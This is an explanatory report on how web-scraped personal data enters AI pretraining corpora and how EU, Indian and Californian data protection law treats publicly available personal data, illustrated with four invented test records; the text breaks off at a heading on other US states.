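# Publicly available personal data in AI pretraining: how national exemptions affect what labs scrape, filter and document

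## How personal data enters a pretraining corpus, and three ways the law treats it

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, most of it copied from the web, on which a developer first trains a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before, and in the process picks up grammar, facts and writing styles. Later, much smaller training stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

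Staff pages, company registers, news reports, forums and blogs all contain personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. Most of these people have never dealt with the company that trains a model on it. Data protection laws differ on whether this information stays protected once anyone can read it online. India and a number of US states leave public personal data wholly or partly unregulated. Singapore and Canada drop the need for consent but keep other duties. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no exemption for it. A developer could respond to these differences when choosing which pages to collect, how to filter and document them, or where to train.

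### From web page to model

Some developers collect web text with their own crawler, a program that saves a page, then follows its links and does the same with the pages they lead to. Many also download an archive that someone else has crawled. The best known belongs to Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to supply researchers who had no crawling infrastructure. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, which anyone can download for free from servers in Virginia.

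Common Crawl says its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. The August crawl took two weeks, reached 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites) and added 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). This is still a sample, which the organisation's main crawl engineer called "very, very small" beside the whole web in an interview quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). Baack also found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. The evidence for newer models is thinner because many developers no longer disclose their data. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic that names OpenAI,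 Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the archive's users.

Common Crawl's crawler does not log in to websites, and it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Both limits follow the wishes of the site's owner, who is often not the person a page describes.

Few developers publish in full what they do next. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, does so for its model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, many of them repeat captures of the same page. It extracted the readable text from the page code. It then dropped spam and adult sites, along with documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or had no English text, which left 38.8 billion documents.

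These rules are meant to improve quality, and their effects on personal data are incidental. A register page made up of dates and codes may fail the test for letters that a chatty blog passes. The language rule matters more for comparing countries. *CuraWeb* (2026), another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, also kept only English documents, so people described online only in Tamil or Korean will hardly appear in either corpus. Developers of multilingual models keep far more of those pages.

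Next Ai2 removed duplicates. Deleting exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Deleting near-copies, and keeping the most recently crawled version of each, cut it to 9.8 billion. Ai2 then removed long passages that recurred across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies had a similar effect in *CuraWeb*, cutting 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Deduplication reduces how often a fact about somebody appears in the training data, but by design it leaves one copy. If a blogger deletes a page, the last capture before the deletion is the one kept.

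Finally, Ai2 sorted the documents by topic and quality and sampled a training mix from them, deliberately repeating some of the better ones. Common Crawl pages supplied 76% of the mix's 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Ai2's main account of the web pages lists no step aimed at personal data. Ai2 does describe one for the academic PDFs its own crawler collected, a filter that removed 4.9% of the documents. *K2-V2* (2025), on another openly documented model, describes removing personal data from Common Crawl pages, so practice varies even among developers who disclose it.

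Each stage also creates a copy: the raw file in the archive, the extracted text on the developer's machines, the cleaned corpus, and sometimes a public release that thousands of others download. These copies remain after the original page is deleted. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to The Atlantic, explains that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl excludes the address from later crawls and blocks access through its search tools, but leaves the old files unchanged.

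*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators built from Common Crawl. The audit found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. It also estimated that the curators' face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces. These counts are for images and do not carry over to text corpora, but the route from website to archive to dataset to model is the same. The paper also describes a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, and asked for their removal. One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting the image was responsible.

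Training is the last step, after which the model itself may hold personal data, in the sense that someone can extract it by prompting. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) prompted six of the open Pythia models with passages from their own training text, each cut off where a piece of personal data began. The two largest models completed nearly 20% of the email addresses and more than 14% of the IP addresses exactly. An email address can be easy to guess from a name and an employer, so some of those matches may not be memorized. *Hubble* (2025) partly avoided this problem by adding invented biographies to a corpus before training on it. For the biographies repeated most, an attacker who had the surrounding text could recover the email address from one of the models 86% of the time. The success rate fell when the attacker started with less information.

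How often a passage recurs in the training text is one of the strongest influences on whether a model reproduces it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models reproduced duplicated passages much more often than passages that appeared once, and larger models and longer prompts raised the rate. A person whose details appear on dozens of copied pages is therefore more exposed than someone mentioned on a single page. Deduplication reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

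### Who collects the data, and who answers for it

The most detailed official account of how the law applies to these steps is the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted the draft in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. The draft interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Web scraping is the automated collection and storage of content from websites. The EDPB considers that the GDPR covers extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing this content wherever these steps involve personal data.

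The guidelines distinguish targeted scraping, which uses criteria such as a single language, topic or group of websites, from untargeted scraping, which follows every link the scraper discovers. Ai2's PDF crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories, is closer to targeted scraping, and Common Crawl is closer to untargeted scraping. An organisation that scrapes without criteria may know very little about whose data it holds.

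Legal duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. If a developer hires a scraping firm and tells it what to collect, the developer is normally the controller and the firm only acts on its instructions. If a developer downloads a dataset that another organisation scraped, the EDPB treats each organisation as responsible for its own part, so the developer needs its own legal justification for reusing the data. Two organisations that plan the scraping and the model together may be jointly responsible.

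The guidelines do not address organisations that scrape only to hold datasets for others, such as Common Crawl. Common Crawl told a UK government consultation on copyright that whoever trains on the data, rather than the archive, should apply any opt-outs. If regulators took the same view of personal data, the whole burden of applying opt-outs would fall on developers who never visited the websites. The division between archive and developer is less clear for CommonPool, because its curators released a table of links and a download script, so everyone who uses the dataset scrapes the images again.

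Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis to process personal data, and two bases come up constantly in arguments about AI training. One is consent, a person's agreement to a specific use of their data. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping, since the scraper has no contact with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them. It adds that a person's decision to put their data on an open web page does not count as consent to scraping, and neither does the lack of a robots.txt file.

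The other basis, legitimate interests, does not require consent but has three conditions. The controller must have a real and lawful interest, such as developing a chatbot. The processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. The rights and interests of the people whose data is processed must not outweigh the controller's interest. The EDPB counts several factors in those people's favor, including the sensitivity of the data, what they could reasonably expect when they published it, and the difficulty of deleting personal data from a trained model.

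This part of EU law may soon change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed to write legitimate interests into the GDPR as a basis for developing AI. The Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and observers do not expect the European Parliament to settle its position before February 2027.

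### Three legal designs

The EDPB's doubts about consent point to a problem for every legislature. A law that makes consent the normal condition for using personal data comes close to forbidding large-scale scraping of pages about people, because nobody can ask millions of strangers. Many legislatures have therefore written a public-data exemption, a rule that lifts some or all data protection duties for publicly available personal data. These exemptions come in a strong form and a weak form, and some laws have none.

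| Design | What happens to public personal data | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The law does not apply to it, so no duty follows | India; US states such as California and Oregon |
| Consent exception | The organisation needs no consent, but other duties remain | Singapore, Canada and others |
| No exemption | Every duty applies, including the need for a legal basis | EU, UK |

The table overstates the contrast. In the EU and the UK, a developer that passes the legitimate interests test may train on the same page of public personal data that an Indian developer uses without any test. The laws differ in what the developer has to do and be able to show. An exemption covers only data that meets its definition of "publicly available". Whether data qualifies can depend on who published it, whether a law required publication, or how widely it circulated, and the criteria vary by country.

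### Four test records

Four invented records, all of which a crawler could fetch without a password, bring out where these definitions divide.

- A woman posts a short biography on her own blog, with her name, home town and career. She chose to publish it, for anyone to read, though she was not thinking of AI training when she did.
- A company register lists a man as a director, with his name and an official address. The law requires the register to publish the entry, and he cannot decline if he wants the post.
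- A stranger writes on an open forum that a named neighbour has epilepsy. The neighbour did not publish this and may not know that it is there. Information about health also belongs to the GDPR's special category data, which gets stricter protection than the rest.
- A job applicant's résumé, with a phone number and home address, sits on a web server that a recruiter forgot to secure. Anyone who finds the link can open it, although neither the applicant nor the recruiter meant to make it public.

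## India: public data outside the law

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, after more than five years of drafts. DeepStrat's *India's Privacy Bill (DPDP, 2023)*, which compares the 2023 text with the 2022 draft, describes the exemption for public data as new. The exemption takes effect in May 2027, along with the duties it lifts, so no case has yet tested its wording.

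### What section 3(c)(ii) takes out of the Act

Under section 3, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) covers the processing of digital personal data in India, and processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. Processing includes collecting, storing, organising and using data, so the Act applies to a developer that scrapes pages about people and trains on them.

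Section 3(c)(ii) then excludes part of this data from the Act. The exclusion covers personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the Data Principal, the Act's term for the person the data describes, and personal data that somebody else made public because Indian law required it. The Act therefore does not require a developer that trains only on such data to obtain consent, send notices, or secure or erase the data.

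The word "made" is the easy part to interpret. The Act's example is a person who puts her personal data on social media while blogging her views, and the Act does not apply to that data.

"Caused to be made" extends the exclusion to data that people get someone else to publish for them. A speaker who sends her biography to a conference for its website has presumably caused its publication. But if a platform makes profiles public unless users object, it is unclear whether a user who never opened the settings page has caused her profile to be published. Darugar and Rajkotwala, in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, a critical reading of the exclusion, count this among the questions that the Act leaves open.

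The Act does not define "publicly available", and Darugar and Rajkotwala note that the 2025 Rules, which fill in much of the Act's detail, do not either. It is unclear whether a page that anyone can read after free registration counts, or how long data stays public. *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, raises the case of data that was public when a developer collected it but has since gone offline. This will come up often with archives such as Common Crawl. A developer would argue that the exclusion depends on how the data became public, and that later deletion does not end it.

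The part about legal duties applies only if the publisher has a duty to publish, not just permission, and that duty comes from a law in force in India. A crawler fetches Indian, British and Brazilian company registers in the same way, but only the Indian one can meet both conditions.

For anyone under eighteen, the Act's definition of Data Principal includes the parents. A mother who posts about her twelve-year-old's illness may therefore count as the Data Principal making the data public, which would take that data out of the Act. A court might resist this reading, because the Act elsewhere requires verifiable parental consent before anyone processes a child's data.

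### Data that other people published

The exclusion depends on who made the data public, so publishing a page generally excludes only the author's own details from the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act still covers personal data that other people share on blogs, on social media or in public directories. By the same logic, the Act also covers most news reporting about named people, because newspapers usually have no legal duty to publish it. If a blogger writes on one page about her own career and her sister's divorce, the Act covers only the information about the divorce, but a developer that saves the page processes both.

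For data the Act covers, section 4 allows only two grounds for processing. One is consent, which must be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative action. The controller (the Act's term is Data Fiduciary) must first send a notice describing the data and the purpose, and in a dispute it must prove both the notice and the consent. Getting this consent for scraped pages is no more workable than it is under the GDPR.

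The other ground is a closed list of "certain legitimate uses" in section 7, which includes state benefits and functions, court orders, medical emergencies, disasters and employment. The entry closest to a developer's situation covers data that a person voluntarily gave the controller for a stated purpose, but the people on a scraped page did not give their data to the developer. The list has no equivalent of legitimate interests. For ordinary personal data that somebody else published, the Indian Act is therefore stricter on paper than the GDPR, under which a developer can at least argue that those people's interests do not override its own.

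Sections 11 and 12 of the Act let people access their data, and have it corrected or erased, only if they earlier consented to the processing or volunteered the data. These rights therefore don't cover someone whose details a lab took from a stranger's post. She could still object that the lab had no ground to process her data, first to the lab and then to the Data Protection Board, the regulator that the Act creates.

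Of the four test records, the woman's blog biography is the simplest. It nearly matches the Act's own illustration of data outside its scope, so a developer may copy it and train on it, and she has no claim under the Act.

The director's entry also falls outside the law if the register is Indian and a statute requires it to publish. If the register is foreign, a developer working in India would have to argue that the director "caused" the publication by taking a post that requires it. That is arguable, but it would stretch the word to cover any publication that people accept as a condition of something else. A commercial website that copies the Indian register has no duty to publish anything, but the exclusion attaches to the personal data that the registrar made public, so the copy should probably stay outside too. A developer that holds only the copy may not know where it came from, though.

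The Act covers the forum post about the neighbour's epilepsy because the neighbour did not publish it and no law required the stranger to. The Act does not define health data as a special class, so the post gets the same protection as a phone number would. That protection is enough here, because the developer needs a legal ground to process the post and has none.

On the better reading, the Act also covers the leaked résumé. The applicant sent it to one recruiter, who had no duty to publish it. Darugar and Rajkotwala propose testing whether data became public through a person's meaningful choice rather than through mere technical visibility. This test would defeat a developer's argument that anyone could open the file and that the applicant had put it into circulation. The leak is probably also a personal data breach on the recruiter's part, since the Act defines a breach to include accidental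 disclosure.

### The government's answers in Parliament

The government has described the law differently. In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, that scraping public user data is subject to the Information Technology Act of 2000 and to the new data protection Act, including its consent requirement. He took the same position when a member later asked how the government would stop social media companies from misusing scraped user data to train AI. His reply of 7 February, *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025), lists "web scraping of publicly available user data" among the activities for which organisations must obtain consent, with penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). It does not mention section 3(c)(ii).

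The answer conflicts with the statute on data that people publish themselves. The consent requirement comes from the Act, which does not apply to such data. The illustration in section 3 concerns personal data on social media, which is what the member had asked about. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the exclusion was missing from the 2022 draft and was added deliberately.

A minister's answer cannot amend a statute. The government's best textual argument would be that the opening words of section 3, "Subject to the provisions of this Act", let another section override the exclusion. But none of the Act's duties mentions public data. If the general duty to obtain consent were enough to override the exclusion, the exclusion would have no effect, and courts are reluctant to read a clause that way.

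The answer is accurate for data that the Act still covers despite the exclusion, including forum posts about other people and leaked files. It describes the Act's effect on a whole web crawl more accurately than a claim that all public data is free to use, but it wrongly ignores the large category of data that people put online about themselves.

Prasada also relied on section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to a computer system. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, objects that the section does not address the scraping of openly visible sites. An operator who serves a page to every visitor appears to have authorised the visit, though one whose terms forbid scraping would have a better case. Either way, the permission is the operator's to give, so section 43 does little to protect the neighbour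 on the forum, whose interests the operator may not share.

Even a weak legal reading can deter people when it comes from the government. The government appoints the Data Protection Board's members and may refer cases to it, so a lab that relies on the exclusion risks an inquiry that it would expect to win only on appeal. Sahay describes a civic-technology collective that wanted to build a multilingual model from debates in the lower house of Parliament and the Constituent Assembly, which drafted the Constitution in 1946–50, but did not know whether the project was lawful. Under the statute's wording, what speakers said about themselves in public is safe to use, but what they said about other people is safe only if a law obliges the publisher to release the debates.

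### The industry's request for a wider exemption

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), the main industry body for digital companies, asked the government for an interim exemption from the Act for companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models, according to Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025). The exemption would go further than section 3(c)(ii).

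To rely on the exclusion, a company has to know that the person concerned, or someone legally required to publish the data, made it public. IAMAI called it impractical to check this for everything publicly accessible online, where people repost each other's material. It gave the example of data that someone posted to meet a legal obligation and others later republished. IAMAI also warned that the uncertainty would slow innovation and burden startups most.

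A scraped page contains its address and text, and neither reliably shows who first released a given fact about a person. A developer could sort websites roughly, keeping official Indian registers and personal blogs and dropping forums, but blogs mention other people and registers are copied elsewhere. The developer would have to check each fact separately. IAMAI's request also implies that the industry does not think the existing exclusion is enough for training on the open web, so it is hard to describe India as a country where public data is simply unregulated.

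However, a full exemption for training is much broader than the problem requires. Uncertainty about who published a record could justify a defence for developers who took reasonable care. A full exemption would also cover the neighbour's epilepsy and the leaked résumé, where someone else plainly published the information, and so remove protection from people who had no say in publication.

The Act already lets the government grant such an exemption. Under section 17(5), the government can declare, within five years of the section taking effect, that any provision does not apply to a class of controllers for a set period. Sahay would use this power to exempt startups and researchers, with conditions such as reasonable security and limits on purpose. Section 17(3) is narrower and lets the government relieve startups and others of certain duties, including notice and erasure. It does not cover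 section 4, so a startup would still need consent or a listed use before training on a stranger's forum post.

### The case against a general permission to train

Darugar and Rajkotwala accept that the exclusion is clear and that, where it applies, the Act does not limit the scale or purpose of processing. They object to treating it as general permission for AI training, because real training pipelines mix data that people published themselves with data that they did not. Developers still have duties under the Act for the second kind, even if all the inputs were on the open web. They call this "re-entry" and concede that the term is a descriptive label rather than settled doctrine.

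The argument on mixed datasets is strong because it rests on the current wording of section 3(c)(ii), which excludes particular data and does not mention datasets or websites. Enforcement would be difficult, because someone would have to show that a given corpus contains in-scope data, and outsiders can rarely inspect a corpus. The exemption also gives developers little reason to record where each fact about a person came from, although they would need that record to prove that the exemption applies.

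Developers might instead turn to section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes". The exemption applies only if the developer does not use the data to take any decision specific to the person concerned and follows standards that the government prescribes. The Act does not define research. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing before the Rules came out, found it unclear whether the exemption extends beyond academic institutions to private companies.

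Darugar and Rajkotwala think that companies can qualify for the research exemption in principle, but that commercial training usually won't. They argue that research normally has a defined dataset and a limited aim, while a large model is reusable infrastructure from which nobody can cleanly remove a person's data. They also read the ban on decisions broadly, and argue that once a company deploys a model to score, rank or recommend people, it can no longer claim that the processing is unrelated to decisions.

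This last step is open to challenge. The section bars decisions about the person whose data is used, but a bank that uses a chatbot to assess a loan applicant is making a decision about the applicant, who may not appear in the training corpus. The neighbour on the forum would have a stronger case if an employer asked the model about her and acted on what it reproduced. A developer would find the first part of the argument, about what counts as research, harder to answer, because the developer would have to show that building a commercial product is research and that this research needed the personal data.

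Their constitutional argument starts from *Justice K S Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy. They read it to mean that people keep a privacy interest in information that others can see, and that harm can come from combining and reusing data as well as from exposing it. They do not claim that this overrides the statute. Unless the Supreme Court strikes down or reads down section 3(c)(ii), courts must apply it, though they should interpret it narrowly. The constitutional limits bear mainly on the state and on future legislation, so the blogger can make little use of the judgment against a private lab today. It could matter more in doubtful cases, such as default settings, where a court must choose between a wide and a narrow meaning of "caused".

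Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Data Protection Board to settle those cases by defining "made publicly available". The Board may not have that power. Section 27 allows it to investigate, impose penalties and give binding directions to the people involved in a case, but lists no power to define terms for everyone. A general definition would more likely come from government rules or Parliament.

### Where the law stands

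The Act's definitions and the provisions that set up the Board have applied since 13 November 2025. Sections 3 to 5 and 7 to 17, which contain the scope rules, most of the duties and the research exemption, take effect eighteen months later, on 13 May 2027 according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. Until then the Act does not restrict scraping for AI training, so developers do not need its exclusion for publicly available data.

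The Board exists in law but has no chairperson or members. *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May and had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. Courts were already referring litigants to the Board in August (Chaudhary, 2026, *India's Data Protection Board*). Since 13 November, companies that want to become consent managers, which let people give and withdraw consent in one place, have been able to apply to the Board for registration (Verma, 2026, *DPDP Dilemma*).

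Official guidance has not changed how the Act treats public data. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), an order that the government issued under the Act in autumn 2026 dealt with audits and with consent for children and people with disabilities. Darugar and Rajkotwala stress that the ministry's AI guidelines bind no one and can neither widen nor narrow section 3(c)(ii). A developer could follow them in full and still have no lawful ground for using the forum post.

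The Supreme Court may act before the duties begin. The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 media outlets, has challenged the Act because it has no exemption for journalism. Its members object that the rules on notice, consent and deletion would obstruct investigative reporting (Kumar, 2026, *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*). Their counsel called the lack of an exemption a form of pre-censorship (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*). On 27 October 2026 the court asked the government to respond, including on a request to suspend the disputed provisions (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Data protection law challenge*). It listed the case for 17 November with other pending petitions (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*).

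Other petitions concern the Right to Information Act, under which citizens can request government records. An amendment removed a clause that allowed officials to disclose personal information in the public interest. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information* that the court spoke of balancing the right to information against privacy. The outcome could affect how much personal data public bodies release, and so how much can reach the web that way.

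The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, denies that the Act limits press freedom and has invited editors to propose changes. Kumar's sources say the government is open to an amendment protecting journalism. Such an amendment would let newspapers publish stories about named people without their consent. Unless the amendment also covered reuse, a lab would still need its own legal ground to scrape those stories.

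## United States: public data outside the definition of personal information

The United States has no general federal data protection law, and the nearest equivalents to India's Act are state laws. California passed the first comprehensive one, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018, and voters amended it by ballot initiative in 2020. The CCPA's exclusion for public data is wider than the one in India's Act. The exclusion also protects a company that has good reason to think information is public, and it can cover what one person repeats about another.

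The CCPA gives rights to California residents, whom it calls consumers. It binds for-profit companies that do business in the state and meet one of several size tests, such as annual revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation. It covers a large commercial lab wherever the lab has its headquarters, but normally not a nonprofit like Common Crawl. The Act defines collecting to include receiving or accessing information by any means, so a lab that downloads somebody else's crawl is collecting information, as is a lab that runs its own crawler.

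### The definition of "publicly available"

Section 1798.140(v) of the state's Civil Code defines personal information and then excludes "publicly available" information from it. AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces the text. Information is publicly available if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It comes from federal, state or local government records, through a lawful release.
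- A business "has a reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to the general public.
- The consumer disclosed it to somebody without restricting it to a specific audience, and that person made it available.

Biometric information that a business collects about a consumer without their knowledge does not count as publicly available. The section separately excludes "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern" from the definition of personal information.

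The 2018 Act exempted only government records, and only for uses compatible with the government's purpose in keeping or publishing them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to narrow the exclusion. The California Legislature's *AB 874*, a 2019 amendment, deleted the compatibility condition, so a lab may train on a state register regardless of why the state keeps it. Hong and colleagues write that public data may lose the exemption if a company uses it for a purpose other than the original one, but this describes the 2018 text better than the current one.

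The 2020 initiative added the other two descriptions. The reasonable-basis test depends on what a company has grounds to believe, so information can be exempt even if the belief is wrong. In India, a developer that is wrong about who published something has no exemption. The CCPA's exemption for information from widely distributed media also covers most news reporting about named people, which the Indian exclusion does not. The CCPA does not define "widely distributed". A national newspaper's website clearly qualifies, but a small forum that anyone can open and few people read may not.

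The rule about audiences has drawn the most criticism. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that anything a person tells a single company arguably becomes public unless she instructs the company not to pass it on, which could "swallow the whole of CCPA". A court could read the rule more narrowly. Because the phrase defines "publicly available", the court could require the recipient to have released the information to the public, not merely sold it to another company. Business groups defend the rule with the example of a person who gives her details to an event organiser for a public list of speakers. California's wording covers that case, whereas a developer in India would have to argue that the exemption there applies.

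The biometric exception matters little for text. Even for photographs it is narrow, because the CCPA counts physical characteristics as biometric information only if somebody uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. Training an image generator on portraits does not obviously meet that condition. Hong and colleagues treat every face image as biometric data, a broader definition than the CCPA's.

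The Act does not cover publicly available information, even if it is sensitive, so public details of a person's health, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status are excluded on the same terms as a job title.

### The four records in California

Suppose the four people are all California residents. The woman's blog biography is outside the CCPA because she made it available to the general public herself.

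The director's entry also falls outside the definition if an American public body runs the register. Lawful release is enough, whereas in India the body would need a legal duty to publish. The words "federal, state, or local" are hard to apply to a foreign register. If the man directs a British company, a lab would have a stronger argument that he disclosed his details to the registrar and did not restrict the audience. The statute's wording makes no exception for people who could not restrict it.

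Whether the Act covers the forum post may depend on a conversation that the lab cannot learn about by crawling. If the neighbour told the stranger about her epilepsy and did not ask him to keep it to himself, the audience rule may put the post outside the Act. If he saw her have a seizure, or heard about it from somebody else, that rule does not apply. The lab would then have to show a reasonable basis for thinking that the forum is widely distributed media, or that she had made her condition public. A post by someone else is poor evidence that she had made it public, and a private person's epilepsy is unlikely to be a matter of public concern.

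The leaked résumé is an even harder case. The applicant disclosed it to a recruiter, who left it on an open server. A court could find that sending a résumé to one recruiter restricts it to a specific audience, but the CCPA does not say whether a restriction must be explicit. The lab could also rely on the reasonable-basis test, since people often post their own résumés.

Hong and colleagues found an example of this difficulty. They traced an image of a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the holder's name, then found a copy on an unrelated image host. Someone who saw only the copy could not tell whether the holder had posted it or somebody had leaked it. Hong and colleagues also correctly observe that a leaked database on a forum is not "lawfully made available". But the test concerns the lab's belief, so leaked data loses the exemption only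 if the lab had reason to suspect a leak.

### What the Act requires when it applies

Losing the exemption has smaller consequences for a lab in California than in India, where it would need consent or a use listed in the law. The CCPA generally lets a company collect an adult's personal information without consent, but the company must disclose what kinds of information it holds. Consumers can demand to see, correct or delete their information, stop the company from selling or sharing it, and limit the use of sensitive information.

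The right to delete has covered only information that a company collected from the consumer. It has not covered scraped pages, which a lab collects from websites, so the applicant could not have had the résumé deleted even if the CCPA covered it. According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), SB 923, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026, extends the right to information that a company collected about a consumer from any source. The company may keep a minimal record to make sure the information stays deleted. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026).

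Hong and colleagues suggest that a Californian whose photo or essay a company took from the web could still demand deletion. But that right covers only personal information, and the exclusion for publicly available information removes the blogger's biography from that category, so the right doesn't help her.

The CCPA may also apply to trained models. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, provides that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Industry groups objected that model weights are only numbers, from which nobody can retrieve or delete one person's data. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that a model can reproduce long stretches of its training text and so resembles a compressed file, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The extraction experiments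 on Pythia and *Hubble* support her argument for text that recurs often in training, but give much less reason to think that a model could output a résumé that appeared once in its training data.

Staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), which enforces the CCPA, described the amendment as a helpful restatement of existing law. The amendment does not change the status of public information, which remains outside the definition of personal information when it is in a model.

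### Whether wholesale scraping meets the test

Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption cannot cover a web-scraped dataset as a whole, because it requires a case-by-case check of how the information became public and who released it. They accept that material from news sites and people's own public posts may qualify. But people who run a scraper that saves everything don't make this check, so it is hard to see what basis they could have for believing that any single item qualifies.

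The dataset's curators warned in their documentation that it was highly likely to contain sensitive data, and an audit later found passport and card numbers in it. A lab that downloads a dataset with such a warning can hardly claim it assumed that everyone in the data had chosen to publish their information.

The best reply starts with an argument that a coalition of business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, made to the Assembly committee in June 2026. The coalition said that companies cannot investigate the circumstances of every disclosure years later, and that the CCPA recognises this by requiring a reasonable belief instead of perfect knowledge. A lab could add that its crawler never logs in, and that people put most open pages on the web deliberately.

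Labs have a sound basis for treating blogs and news sites as public data, but a weak one for forums, where people write about each other, and for stray files on open servers. A lab that sorted its sources by type could probably defend most of its corpus, but one that kept everything would have trouble defending the forum posts and stray files, which also tend to contain the most harmful disclosures.

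The regulator's staff and the business coalition disagree about the "reasonable basis" test. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo from the agency's deputy director of policy to its board, objects that companies can escape the Act "simply by asserting a belief", while the coalition calls the test objective. On the coalition's reading, a lab needs real grounds for its belief, which is close to what Hong and colleagues demand, but on Mahoney's reading the current exemption has almost no limit. The wording favours the coalition, since a "reasonable basis" has to be something a court can examine.

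Mahoney recommended support for SB 435, a bill by Senator Aisha Wahab. It would have exempted only information that the consumer or widely distributed media had actually made public, regardless of what the company believed, and it would have abolished the audience rule. Mahoney presented both changes as a response to data brokers and "the mass scraping of online data". The coalition answered that a company could then break the law because of a faulty release it could not have known about. According to the California Legislature's *SB 435* (2026), a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. The legislative session ended that month, so the 2020 wording remains in force.

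An early version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 1008 provided that information scraped from websites by automated mass extraction was not publicly available. A coalition of trade associations objected that public information does not become private because of how somebody reads it, and that the provision would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the provision, but the coalition still asked Newsom to veto the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) called the dropped version "even more problematic".

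This episode supports the conclusion that scraping does not by itself disqualify information from the exemption, but the information still has to fit one of the three descriptions. A lab would overstate the evidence if it cited the episode to show that lawmakers chose to leave scraped data exempt.

The free-speech objection would matter in court too. The business groups rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law against selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court reasoned that creating and disseminating information is speech. The Assembly committee responded in its analysis that Vermont had singled out one kind of speaker and one purpose, while SB 435 did not. This is a good answer to the *Sorrell* argument, but it does not settle the broader claim that a state may not stop people from reading and using what is lawfully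 public.

No court has settled how far that claim protects model training. The CCPA's disclosure and deletion duties are also lighter than Vermont's ban, which makes them easier to defend. Still, a court could avoid the constitutional question by reading the exemption broadly, which would favour the labs.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether scraping for AI training meets the reasonable-basis test. Mahoney's memo is only a staff opinion about a bill. A ruling may be slow to come because only the California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general can enforce this part of the CCPA. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

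### Other states and Congress

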